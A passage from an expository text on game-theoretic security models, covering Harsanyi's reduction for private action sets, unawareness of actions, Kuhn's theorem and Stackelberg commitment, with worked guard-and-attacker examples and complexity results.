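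Once r passes 0.8, an unrestricted attacker cannot keep that total at 1/5 even by striking site 1 every time. The defender then guards only site 2 and loses 4(1 − r). (At exactly 0.8, any p from 0 to 0.8 gives the same loss.)

| Chance that the attacker is restricted | Guard at site 1 | Unrestricted attacker strikes site 1 | Defender's loss | Loss if the defender could recognise the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
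| 0 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

A defender could buy a better lock to keep some attackers out of site 1. If attackers know whether they can open it, the lock in this example reduces the defender's loss only when it stops more than 80% of them. Above that threshold, each further percentage point reduces the loss by 0.04. A lock that stops 60% of attackers therefore leaves the loss at 0.8, but the loss would fall to 0.32 if the defender could also recognise the attackers it stops.

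The record of past attacks would not help the defender estimate r either. If both sides play the equilibrium, one attack in five targets site 1 whether r is 0 or 0.75.

Which attacker benefits from the secrecy depends on r. When r is below 0.8, only the restricted attacker benefits. Its expected payoff is 0.8, and it would get nothing if the defender recognised it. The unrestricted attacker gets 0.8 whether or not the defender recognises it. When r is above 0.8, the guard is always at site 2, so the restricted attacker gets nothing and the unrestricted attacker gets 4.

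As in the earlier example, the defender loses less if the attacker doesn't know either whether it can reach site 1. When r is 0.5 and the attacker can find out only by trying, the defender guards site 1 two thirds of the time and loses 0.67 instead of 0.8.

### What the reduction assumes about rationality

An attacker who cannot reach site 1 won't strike it even by mistake. In Harsanyi's version, it stays away only to avoid the penalty. Stuart and Hu (2002), in *An epistemic analysis of the Harsanyi transformation*, noted that the transformation appears to rely on the players being rational, or even on common belief in rationality, where everyone believes that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. They showed that without common belief, conclusions that hold in the original game may fail in the transformed one.

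This might happen in the guard game. Suppose the defender is certain that the attacker can reach only site 2, but thinks there is a 50% chance that it picks at random from its available actions. In the original game, the attacker has only one action, so the defender keeps the guard at site 2 and loses nothing. In the transformed game, an attacker who picks at random goes to site 1 half the time, so the defender expects a strike there with probability 0.25. If the defender's loss there is still 4 in the model, guarding site 1 saves 1 on average and guarding site 2 saves only 0.75, so the defender moves the guard to site 1, which the attacker cannot reach.

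The attacker's behaviour can change too, even if both players are in fact rational. Suppose an unrestricted attacker believes the defender has mistaken it for a restricted one that picks at random half the time. It should strike site 1 in the original game, where it expects the guard at site 2, but site 2 in the transformed game, where it expects the guard at site 1.

Stuart and Hu showed that a model of beliefs published by Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger in 1995 can preserve the conclusions. In that model, a type specifies a player's action, its payoffs, and its beliefs about the other players' types. The defender's belief about where the attacker will go is therefore an explicit part of the model and need not follow from the attacker's payoffs. The defender can think the attacker is irrational and still assign zero probability to a strike on site 1.

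Lorini and Schwarzentruber formalized the reduction in a 2010 paper, reprinted in a collection edited by Gintis (2017), *Epistemic game theory and modal logic*. They describe a game as a set of possible worlds, in each of which the players choose a particular combination of strategies. To remove uncertainty about strategies, they add a world for each missing combination and give it the lowest possible payoff. In the original worlds, the players consider the same worlds possible as before, so they ignore the added ones. Lorini and Schwarzentruber proved that a player is rational in an original world of the new model exactly when that player was rational there in the old one. What the players know about one another's rationality also stays the same. The logic covers only pure strategies, and they left probabilistic beliefs and Bayesian equilibrium for future work.

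None of this is a problem for an exact Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which every type by definition chooses one of its best actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) says that Harsanyi and later researchers assumed optimal choice by convention when studying Bayesian games, and that his formalism doesn't require it. A defender who wants to allow for an attacker's mistakes has to drop this convention, and should then either use action sets that depend on the type or state explicitly that no type takes an action it doesn't have.

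### How many types there are

Private action sets can require a very large number of types. With k actions, there are 2ᵏ − 1 possible action sets, excluding the empty one. That means 3 sets for two sites to attack, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty, even if all attackers have the same preferences. If their preferences can also differ, the number of types multiplies again.

The direct method shortens the description of a policy by listing only the actions available to each type. With ten sites, Harsanyi's reduction gives each of the 1,023 types all ten actions, so a policy has 10,230 probabilities. The direct method reduces this to 5,120, but the number still roughly doubles with each added site.

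A defender can often rule out most of these types because an attacker who can reach a difficult target can usually reach all the easier ones too. If this always holds, k actions allow only k action sets. Harsanyi's firearms example fits this pattern, since an army with 500 firearms can also fire any smaller number.

In another simple case, each site is open to the attacker with a known probability, independently of the others. With ten sites, ten probabilities then determine the prior, although there are still 1,023 types. If all attackers value the sites alike, the defender can calculate its expected loss without going through the types one by one. For any given defence, the defender ranks the sites by the attacker's expected gain from each. The attacker strikes the first site if that site is open, the second if it is open but the first is not, and so on, so the calculation has ten terms,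 one for each site.

### How large the penalty should be

Harsanyi asked for "extremely low" payoffs without giving a figure. In an exact equilibrium, an unnecessarily large penalty does no harm. But algorithms often find only an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small specified amount by deviating. That amount is commonly measured after rescaling payoffs to run from 0 to 1.

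In the guard game, the attacker's payoffs run from 0 to 4. If the modeller gives a restricted attacker −96 for striking site 1, and credits the defender with 96 to keep the game zero-sum, each player's payoffs have a range of 100. An error of 0.01 on the rescaled payoffs is then an error of 1 in the original payoffs, which is more than the defender's equilibrium loss of 0.8. A guard who never leaves site 1, facing attackers who always strike site 2, would count as an approximate equilibrium, because the attackers cannot do better and the defender could gain only 1 by moving the guard.

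A much smaller penalty is enough to rule out the missing action. A restricted attacker never gets less than 0 at site 2, so any negative payoff for site 1 makes site 1 strictly worse. A payoff of exactly 0 would not be low enough, because when r is 0.9 and the guard is always at site 2, a restricted attacker would get 0 at either site. The game would have additional equilibria in which the restricted attacker goes to site 1 up to five ninths of the time, even though it cannot get in.

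In an approximate equilibrium, a very small penalty causes a different error. If a type may give up as much as ε and the penalty is c, a restricted attacker can strike site 1 with a probability of up to ε/c. With an error of 0.01 on the rescaled payoffs, the figures are:

| Penalty | Range of payoffs | Error in original units | Highest chance that a restricted attacker strikes site 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
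| 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.08 | 2% |
| 96 | 100 | 1.00 | about 1% |

Raising the penalty from 4 to 96 roughly halves the chance of an impossible strike, but it multiplies the error in everything else by more than twelve. The penalty should therefore be only slightly larger than needed to make the missing action clearly worse.

These figures apply the error limit to each type's interim payoff. If the algorithm limits only the attacker's average gain over all types, a rare type can give up much more, twenty times as much if its probability is 0.05. With a penalty of 1, the limit of 0.05 would then not stop that type from striking site 1 every time it appears, as long as the guard is always at site 2. An algorithm that accepts a separate list of actions for each type avoids this problem. The payoffs keep their original range of 4, so an error of 0.01 amounts to 0.04, and no attacker strikes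 a site it cannot reach.

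## When the defender has not thought of some of the attacker's actions

Harsanyi's reduction covers only actions that all the players know about, so it fails when the attacker has an action the defender has never thought of. Game theorists call this unawareness. An unaware defender cannot give a probability to the attacker getting in through the roof, as a merely uncertain defender could, because the possibility has never occurred to them. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, give the examples of a company that counts on its customers not knowing they can complain, and an army with a technology its enemy does not know about.

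Suppose the guard game has three sites, each worth 1, and the defender has overlooked site 3. The defender guards sites 1 and 2 half the time each and expects to lose 1/2. The attacker strikes site 3 every time, so the defender loses 1. A defender who knew about site 3 would guard each site a third of the time and lose 2/3 on average.

Unawareness also differs from giving an action a low probability, even when both lead the defender to guard the same sites. Suppose the defender knows about site 3 and thinks the attacker can reach it with probability q. If q is below 1/3, the defender should still leave site 3 unguarded, because a guard there would do nothing against the more common attackers who can reach only the other two. But this defender expects a loss of (1 + q)/2 and will start guarding site 3 a third of the time if a report raises q above 1/3, whereas an unaware defender has no q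 to update.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2007), in *Unawareness, Beliefs and Games*, formalize the difference. In an ordinary Bayesian game, every type's beliefs are probabilities over the same set of possible situations. Their model has several such sets, some described in a richer vocabulary than others, and each type's beliefs cover only one of them. If describing an event takes a richer vocabulary than a type has, the event's probability for that type is undefined, not zero. Bayes' rule cannot give the event a probability, because it only redistributes probability among situations the type can already describe. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, therefore separates learning, in which a player discards possibilities, from discovery, in which the player adds new ones.

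### A separate game for each point of view

Halpern and Rêgo illustrate their model with a game between two players, A and B (not the attacker types A and B of the earlier examples). A moves first and can go down, which ends the game, or across, which lets B choose between across and down.

| Moves | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A goes down | 1 | 1 |
| A goes across, B goes across | 0 | 2 |
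| A goes across, B goes down | 2 | 3 |

If both players know all the moves, there is a Nash equilibrium in which A goes across and B goes down. But if A has never thought of B's move down, it believes that going across will give it 0, so it goes down and gets 1. The Nash equilibrium does not predict A's behaviour in this case, because A cannot consider the reply that makes going across worthwhile.

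Halpern and Rêgo describe such situations with several game trees, which they call augmented games. Each tree also records, wherever a player moves, which sequences of moves that player is aware of. One tree is the modeller's and contains every possible move. The others are games that some player, at some point, believes are being played. For every point in every tree, the model specifies which game the player moving there believes is the real one, and where in that game the player thinks it might be. Several conditions keep these views consistent. For example, players never forget moves they were aware of, and they cannot believe another player is aware of a move that they themselves have not thought of.

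In the main version of the example, both players are in fact aware of every move, but A thinks there is a probability p that B has not thought of going down. This requires three games:

- the modeller's game, in which both players are aware of everything
- A's game, which begins with a lottery that makes B unaware with probability p
- the small game, which has no move down for B and which an unaware B would take to be the real one

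A player's strategy in an ordinary game covers everything that might happen. An unaware player cannot make such a plan, because it cannot prepare for a discovery that it cannot imagine. Halpern and Rêgo therefore give a separate strategy to each pair of a player i and a game Γ′ that i might believe in. A generalized Nash equilibrium is a collection σ of these strategies in which, for every such pair and every alternative strategy s,

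EU(σ; i, Γ′) ≥ EU(σ with s in place of i's strategy for Γ′; i, Γ′)

Here EU is the payoff that i would expect if Γ′ were the real game. The example has four pairs:

| Player and believed game | Equilibrium choice |
|---|---|
| A, believing A's game | across if p < 1/2, down if p > 1/2 |
| A, believing the small game | down |
| B, believing the modeller's game | down |
| B, believing the small game | across |

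The second row exists only in the mind of an unaware B, who thinks that A has not thought of the missing move either. The first row determines what A actually does. Going across gives A a payoff of 2 with probability 1 − p and 0 with probability p, or 2 − 2p on average, while going down gives 1. When p is below 1/2, A goes across, and A gets 2 and B gets 3. When p is above 1/2, A goes down and both players get 1. B is aware of its move in both cases, so in the second case A's mistaken doubt lowers A's payoff by 1 and B's by 2.

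A Bayesian game with private action sets would also predict this choice by A, because A knows the full list of moves and can treat B as one of two types, one of which cannot go down. The separate games are needed to describe how an unaware B sees the situation and to cover cases where A has overlooked the move.

The example has another equilibrium for every value of p, in which A goes down and even an aware B plans to go across. B loses nothing by this plan because A never gives it the move. Game theorists sometimes defend such plans by supposing that each player writes a computer program at the start and lets it play. Rêgo and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, point out that this defence fails when players can become aware of new moves during the game. A player who discovers a new move has to rewrite the program, and can then remove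 a threat that it would not want to carry out.

Small doubts about what A has thought of can also upset this equilibrium. If B thinks there is a 1% chance that A has not thought of going down, and so will go across, B gains 0.01 on average by planning to go down itself. B's original plan is "weakly dominated", meaning the alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Such doubts can upset any equilibrium that relies on a weakly dominated plan.

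### Why an equilibrium always exists

Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game of this kind has a generalized Nash equilibrium. Like Harsanyi, they convert the problem into an ordinary game:

1. Nature draws one of the augmented games, each of which has a positive probability.
2. Play follows the tree of that game, leaving out any move that the player concerned is unaware of.
3. Each pair of a player and a believed game becomes a separate player, who moves wherever someone with that view would move.
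4. This player receives its usual payoff if nature has drawn the game it believes in, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, the version of A who believes A's game is the real one moves in both that game and the modeller's game, and must make the same choice in both. It receives a payoff only in A's game, so its choice depends on p and not on what the real B is aware of.

The probabilities in the first step make no difference as long as they are positive, because they only multiply each player's payoffs by a constant, as in Selten's version of a Bayesian game. The Nash equilibria of the ordinary game therefore match the generalized equilibria of the original one. The ordinary game always has at least one Nash equilibrium, even if there are infinitely many views (as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), because each new player has finitely many strategies and depends on finitely many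 others.

Only an outside analyst could write down this ordinary game, since it contains moves that some players have never thought of. The game can also be very large, and Halpern and Rêgo left open whether generalized equilibria can be computed efficiently in useful special cases.

The same proof covers players who disagree about the payoffs or whose beliefs do not come from a common prior, but this flexibility means the model rules out fewer outcomes. Rêgo and Halpern studied one-shot games in which the players are aware of every move but may disagree about which game they are playing. In these games, the generalized equilibrium is closely related to rationalizability, a weaker concept requiring only that each strategy be a best reply to some reasonable belief about the other players. An analyst who can choose the players' views freely can justify any rationalizable strategy, so a sharper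 prediction requires evidence about what each side believes.

### Suspecting that something is missing

A defender may suspect that the attacker has another option without knowing what it is. Halpern and Rêgo represent this "awareness of unawareness" by adding a virtual move to the defender's view of the game. This move stands for whatever the attacker might do that the defender cannot describe. If the defender has no idea what would follow, it can estimate the payoffs, much as a chess program searches to a certain depth and then scores the position. An equilibrium always exists, but it depends on these estimates.

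Suppose A has not thought of B's move down but suspects that B has a second move. A guesses that this move would give A a payoff of x and B a payoff of y. If y is below 2, A expects B to go across, so A goes down whatever x is. If y is above 2, A expects B to use the unknown move, so A goes across only if x is above 1. The true values are x = 2 and y = 3, but a rough guess is often good enough. If A's guess for y is above 2, A makes the right choice with a guess for x of 1.1 or 10, but the wrong choice with a guess of 0.9.

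The exact value of x matters more if A is unsure whether the second move exists. If A believes it exists with probability s, and y is above 2, A goes across when sx is greater than 1. That requires s to be above 1/2 if x is 2, but only above 1/10 if x is 10.

In the guard game, a guess of this kind can affect decisions that depend on the defender's expected loss without affecting how it should guard the sites it knows. Suppose the defender knows of two sites worth 1 each and suspects that a third exists but cannot locate it. It guesses that a strike there would gain the attacker g. Guarding the two known sites equally often is a best choice for every value of g, since the defender cannot protect the unknown site. Its expected loss is then the larger of 1/2 and g.

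But the defender might also spend resources searching for the missing site. If the defender finds it and the attacker knows this, the defender can spread the guard over all three sites. When g is above 1/2, the defender's loss then falls to 2g/(2g + 1).

| Guessed value g | Loss without a search | Loss after finding the site | Most that a successful search is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
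| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

Doubling the guess from 1 to 2 more than triples the value of the search, and the defender has little evidence to base the guess on. The defender could instead plan for the worst case, but would still have to decide how bad that might be.

### Types with different vocabularies

The model of Heifetz and colleagues is closer to Harsanyi's, because awareness is part of a player's type. Each type still maximises its own expected payoff, but it considers only the situations and opposing types it can conceive of. With finitely many types and actions, an equilibrium exists by Nash's theorem.

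A type with a narrow view cannot conceive of types with a wider one, so its choice does not depend on theirs. A type with a wider view may face the narrow type and must take its behaviour as given. Heifetz and colleagues call this "the tyranny of the unaware". One can therefore find an equilibrium by solving the game for the narrowest types first, then holding their choices fixed while solving for the wider ones.

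For example, suppose the attacker knows about all three sites and the defender has overlooked site 3 with probability u. An unaware defender guards sites 1 and 2 half the time each, whatever u is. If u is 1/2, an aware defender compensates by guarding site 3 two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time. Averaged over the two types, the defender then guards each site a third of the time. The attacker strikes all three equally often and succeeds with probability 2/3. Both types of defender therefore have the same average loss of 2/3, although the unaware one expects to lose only 1/2.

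An aware defender can make up for an unaware one leaving site 3 unguarded only if u is at most 2/3. If u is higher, the attacker always strikes site 3 and an aware defender always guards it, so the defender loses whenever it is unaware.

Unawareness can even be an advantage when the players' interests are not directly opposed. Suppose two firms have no costs and sell at a price of 1 minus their total output. If both are aware of each other, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. A firm that has never thought it might have a rival produces 1/2, as a monopolist would. If the rival knows this, its best reply is to produce 1/4, and the unaware firm earns 1/8 instead of 1/9.

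In parallel work, Sadzik required a narrow type's action to be an average of what the corresponding wider types would do. Heifetz and colleagues reject this requirement. Someone who has not thought of any reason to save might go shopping, while wider types of the same person would buy bonds or shares, and shopping is not an average of those two actions.

### Kuhn's theorem and growing awareness

For games with several moves, the same three economists later developed a model with a forest of game trees. The richest tree contains every possible move, and the poorer trees leave some out. In ordinary games, an information set is a group of positions, including the actual one, that the player to move cannot tell apart. In the forest, the actual position can be in a rich tree while the player's information set is in a poorer one. For example, if a defender has overlooked site 3, the defender's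 information set is in a tree with two sites. The information set therefore represents both what the player knows and what the player has thought of, which Halpern and Rêgo record separately.

As a player's awareness grows, its information sets can move to richer game trees, so its strategy cannot be a plan made in advance. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, treat a strategy as a list of what the player would do at each information set, including those it cannot yet imagine. They ask whether Kuhn's theorem, a basic result about randomising, still holds for such strategies.

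A player can randomise by drawing a whole plan at the start, which is a mixed strategy, or by making a separate draw at each information set, which is a behaviour strategy. Suppose an attacker scouts one of two sites and then strikes one. Its mixed strategy is to draw "scout and strike site 1" or "scout and strike site 2" with equal probability. A behaviour strategy gives the same result if the attacker scouts each site half the time and then strikes the one it scouted. But this requires the attacker to remember which site it scouted. If it forgets, separate draws will make it strike the other site half the time.

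Kuhn proved in 1953 that every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy exactly when the player has perfect recall, which means that it remembers everything it knew and did at its earlier moves. (For one direction of the theorem, every move must offer at least two actions.) Two strategies are equivalent if they reach every position with the same probability, whatever the other players do. The behaviour strategy's probability for action a at information set h is

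(total probability of the plans that can lead to h and choose a there) / (total probability of the plans that can lead to h)

Foo and Schipper show that perfect recall still guarantees an equivalent behaviour strategy when awareness grows during play, provided that a further condition, nondelusion, holds. Nondelusion requires a player's information set to contain a simplified copy of the player's actual position. Without this condition, a player might invent a false past to explain how it reached that position.

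In their example, player 2 normally chooses between a and b and then, after b, between a′ and b′. Player 1 makes a move that player 2 has never thought of, which takes player 2 straight to the second choice. Player 2 can explain this only by concluding that it chose b earlier. Suppose player 2 has picked one of the plans "a, then a′" and "b, then b′" with equal probability. After the unexpected move, it plays a′ half the time. A behaviour strategy that matches these plans in normal play cannot reproduce this, because player 2 normally reaches the second choice only under the second plan, so the strategy has to choose b′ there every time.

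In ordinary games, if every mixed strategy of a player has an equivalent behaviour strategy, the player has perfect recall. This direction of Kuhn's theorem fails when the player can be unaware of some moves. Foo and Schipper describe a player who is aware of only two of a game's four moves. If the player made either of the other two, it would become aware of both but would not know which one it had made. The player therefore lacks perfect recall. But it cannot choose a move it has not thought of, so this never affects play, and its mixed and behaviour strategies remain equivalent.

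This direction does hold if each player's awareness stays constant along every path of play, even if some players are aware of more than others. The other direction, which does not need this condition, is more useful for computing strategies because it lets an analyst set probabilities separately at each information set.

### After the first surprise

Players are often expected to be in equilibrium because they have played the game many times and learned how the others behave. This reasoning fails if the first round changes what they are aware of. In the guard game with the overlooked site, the defender's even split and the attacker's strike on site 3 form a generalized Nash equilibrium. But once the defender has seen that strike, it will guard the sites differently.

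Schipper makes this objection with the example of a principal who can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She knows of two actions the agent might take, and prefers to delegate in either case. The agent also has a third action, which is best for the agent and gives her nothing. The first time, she delegates and the agent takes the third action, so after that she does the job herself. All previously proposed solution concepts for games with unawareness select the outcome of the first round, although it cannot last. Schipper calls such games "self-destroying".

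Schipper's solution is to follow the players' awareness from one round to the next. After each round, the players move to a "discovered version" of the game, which has the same moves and payoffs but includes what they have become aware of. Awareness never shrinks and there are finitely many moves to discover, so the process eventually reaches a game in which the players discover nothing new. Schipper calls this a self-confirming game, and looks in it for a self-confirming equilibrium, which has three conditions:

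- no player's awareness changes during play
- every player's choices are optimal, given its beliefs, at each point that play actually reaches
- nothing that a player observes contradicts its beliefs

Players can still be wrong about what would happen at points that play never reaches. The principal's original game has no self-confirming equilibrium, because rational play always makes her aware of the third option. Schipper proves that, in every finite game with unawareness, rounds of rationalizable play can lead to a game that has one.

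In the guard game, this takes a single round. The defender loses 1 the first time and 2/3 on average after that, provided it can see where the attacker struck. If the defender knew only that it had lost 1 while the guard was at site 1, it might assume the attacker had struck site 2.

The players may also never discover every action. In a second version of Schipper's example, the agent is unaware of an action the principal could take after one of the agent's options. That action would give both players their best outcome, but the agent never discovers it because the third option looks better than the one that leads to it. The principal would like to tell the agent, but the game gives her no way to.

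An attacker usually has the opposite incentive, to keep its methods secret. Schipper's model leaves this out because it assumes players consider only their payoff in the current round. Suppose the guard game has two rounds, and the overlooked site will be worth 5 in the second. An attacker who strikes there in the first round gains 1, but the defender then learns about the site and holds the attacker to an average of 0.91 in the second round. If the attacker instead strikes one of the known sites first, it gains 0.5 on average in the first round and 5 in the second, for a total of 5.5 instead of 1.91.

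## Committing first, and computing strategies for a single round

In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, but many attackers can watch the defender first. A thief who watches a museum for a month, for example, learns how often the guard stands at each door. Game theorists model such cases with a leader, who fixes a strategy, and a follower, who observes it and picks a best reply. The leader's best strategy in this model is called its commitment strategy, or Stackelberg strategy.

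A small game shows how far this can differ from equilibrium. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader prefers top whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and goes left, so the only Nash equilibrium gives the leader 2. If the leader can commit to bottom, the follower goes right and the leader gets 3. If the leader instead commits to playing top and bottom with equal probability, the follower expects 1/2 from either left or right. If it goes right, the leader gets 3.5, the average of 4 and 3.

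The figure of 3.5 assumes that the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. The usual defence is that the leader can make the follower strictly prefer right by playing bottom 51% of the time, which still gives the leader 3.49. However, *Pure or Unstable* (2026) shows that, for payoffs drawn at random from continuous distributions, the best commitment is almost always either a stable pure strategy or an unstable mixed one, where a small change in how the follower responds can greatly reduce the leader's payoff. In this game, the leader gets 1.5 if the follower breaks the tie the other way. Playing bottom 60% of the time gives the leader 3.4, and the follower still goes right if it misjudges that frequency by a few percentage points.

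### When a commitment is believable

Once the follower has gone right, the leader would rather play top and get 4, so the model requires a commitment that the leader cannot take back, as *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) stresses. It describes committing to a distribution as an even stronger advantage than committing to an action. The follower must know and believe the odds without seeing which action the leader has drawn.

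Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Catcher-Evader Games*, consider commitment the better model when the attacker can learn the defender's strategy by observing it repeatedly, and Nash equilibrium arguably the better one when the attacker cannot. Commitment therefore suits a patrol schedule that runs for months. It also suits a defender who will face many attackers in turn, because quietly abandoning the announced odds changes the frequencies that later attackers see. A check that happens once, in secret, is closer to a simultaneous game, since nobody can verify odds by watching a single round.

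### When the two give the same defence

In a zero-sum game, the defender neither gains nor loses by committing first, because an attacker who knows the defender's odds exactly does no better than one who has worked them out. In the earlier game with types A and B, the equilibrium defence already minimises the defender's loss when each type strikes its better site, so a defender who commits chooses it too. The minimax theorem guarantees the same result in every finite zero-sum game.

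In other games, if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader never does worse by committing, since it could always commit to its equilibrium strategy. Conitzer and Korzhyk's *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* gives an easy proof of von Stengel and Zamir's stronger result that the leader gets at least as much as in any correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by disobeying.

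Committing can change the outcome with little or no change to the defence. In the earlier guard game, a successful strike is worth 3 to the attacker at site A and 1 at site B, but costs the defender 1 at either site. In equilibrium, the guard stands at A 75% of the time and the defender loses 0.5 on average. If the defender instead commits to guarding A 74% of the time, the attacker strictly prefers A, where strikes succeed 26% of the time, so the average loss falls to 0.26. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) shows that in a broad class of games with a single type of attacker, the defender's commitment strategy is also an equilibrium strategy. A defender who is unsure whether the attacker is watching can therefore use it either way.

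With several types, the defence a defender commits to can differ from its equilibrium defence. Suppose A and B value the sites as before (4 and 1 for A, 1 and 2 for B), but A now appears only 10% of the time. The defender loses 8 from a successful strike on site 1 and 1 from a successful strike on site 2, whoever carries it out. In equilibrium, the guard is at site 1 a third of the time, A strikes site 1, B strikes site 2 about 99% of the time, and the defender loses 0.89 on average. If the defender instead commits to guarding site 1 81% of the time, even A strikes site 2, and the average loss falls to 0.81. This cannot be an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because if every attacker struck site 2, the defender would want to move the guard there, and A would return to site 1.

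### Two kinds of computational difficulty

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For a Bayesian game, the input is the list of types, their probabilities and the payoff tables. If the running time grows with the cube of the input's size, doubling the input makes the method take eight times as long. With exponential growth, adding a single type can at least double the running time.

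The set-cover problem is to decide whether some k sets from a given collection together include every item. Anyone can quickly check a proposed choice of k sets, but there can be enormously many choices to try. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly in this way. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every question in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers expect that none exists.

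This label does not suit the search for a mixed equilibrium, because one always exists. The class PPAD covers certain search problems in which a mathematical argument guarantees a solution without providing a fast way to find it. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, study a typical one. The task is to find values that satisfy all the gates at once in a network of simple arithmetic and logical gates whose outputs can feed back into their inputs. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such values exist. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD itself.

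*FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) credits Chen, Deng and Teng with proving that finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Both kinds of hardness concern the worst case, so an algorithm may still solve most practical games quickly.

Whether committing or finding an equilibrium is the easier problem depends on the game:

| Game | Best commitment | A mixed equilibrium |
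|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, many attacker types | one linear program | the same linear program |
| Two players with one type each | polynomial time | PPAD-complete |
| Many attacker types, payoffs listed in full | NP-hard | PPAD-hard |
| Many attacker types, guards assigned to single targets | NP-hard | open, but fast in experiments |

### A linear program for each guess

A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities, and can be solved in polynomial time. To find the best commitment against a single type of follower, the leader solves one linear program for each possible reply. Each program finds the leader's best strategy among those that make that reply optimal for the follower, and the leader keeps the best result overall.

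In the two-by-two game, let x be the probability that the leader plays top. The follower is willing to go left if x is at least 1/2, and the leader then gets 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x, which is at most 2. The follower is willing to go right if x is at most 1/2, and the leader then gets 4x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + x, which is at most 3.5. Conitzer and Korzhyk showed that the separate linear programs can be combined into one.

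With several types, the leader must guess a reply for each of them. The game with the rare but dangerous type A has four combinations, where p is again the probability that the guard is at site 1:

| Guess | Values of p that make it optimal | Defender's loss | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both strike site 1 | at most 1/3 | 8(1 − p) | 5.33 |
| A strikes site 1, B strikes site 2 | 1/3 to 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.1p | 0.83 |
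| A strikes site 2, B strikes site 1 | none | – | – |
| A and B both strike site 2 | at least 0.8 | p | 0.80 |

Each guess is one of the attacker's pure policies, so with ten targets and ten types this method requires solving ten billion linear programs. Many guesses are impossible, like the third one here, but no known method rules out enough of them quickly in every game.

Xu, Freeman and colleagues give an example in *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games* that helps explain the difficulty. A leading firm wants to keep a start-up out of its market. The start-up makes product 1 with probability 0.55 and product 2 with probability 0.45, and only the start-up knows which. The leader has one research team. The start-up will stay out if the team works on its product at least 2/3 of the time for product 1, or 1/2 of the time for product 2. These fractions add up to more than 1, so the leader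 cannot deter both types. It deters the more likely one and succeeds 55% of the time. With many types that each need a different mixture of actions, the leader has to choose which combination of types to deter, and this choice can encode hard combinatorial problems.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that finding the best commitment in a Bayesian game is NP-hard. Approximation does not help much in general. If payoffs are never negative, a leader facing k types can get at least 1/k of the best possible payoff by preparing only for the type that contributes most to its expected payoff. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018) reports that the problem is Poly-APX-complete when the leader's payoff depends on the follower's type, so the share of the optimum that a fast algorithm can guarantee shrinks as the game grows, unless P = NP. The proof does not cover leaders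 whose payoffs are the same for every type.

Defenders often use mixed-integer programming. Yes-or-no variables represent each type's reply, and the solver can rule out many combinations of replies without checking each one, although the running time is still exponential in the worst case. Park and Dagher (2025), in *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, apply this method to honeypots, which are decoy machines that expose intruders. Their attackers differ in what they want and which software exploits they have, so each type has different routes through the network. To keep the problem manageable, they divide the network into layers by distance from the targets, solve each layer separately and combine the results. They report workable running times on networks of up to 500 nodes, but solving the layers separately is easier than solving the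 whole game at once.

### Why zero-sum games are easy, and what signals add

In a zero-sum game, the defender doesn't need to guess the replies. The worst reply for the defender is also the attacker's best one, so a single linear program can cover all of them. For the original game with types A and B, let v_A and v_B stand for the most that each type can expect:

minimise ½v_A + ½v_B
subject to v_A ≥ 4(1 − p), v_A ≥ p, v_B ≥ 1 − p, v_B ≥ 2p and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1

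The solution is p = 0.8, v_A = 0.8 and v_B = 1.6, as before. With one guard, ten targets and ten types, a single program with twenty variables and a hundred of these inequalities replaces ten billion programs. The solution to its dual, a companion linear program, gives the attacker's equilibrium policy. The method fails when the defender's loss differs from the attacker's gain, because the defender's aim is then no longer to minimize the attacker's expected payoff.

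Xu and colleagues found another way to avoid the guesses. Their leader also commits to sending signals about the action it has drawn, and can send different signals to different types. Suppose the leading firm assigns its team to each product half the time. It tells a start-up of type 2 nothing, and that start-up stays out. To a start-up of type 1, it signals "stay out" whenever the team is on product 1 and half the time when the team is on product 2. A start-up that gets this signal believes there is a 2/3 chance of meeting the team, which is just enough to deter it. The leader now succeeds with probability 0.55 × 3/4 + 0.45 = 0.8625. (Xu and colleagues give 0.875, which would be right if the types were equally likely.)

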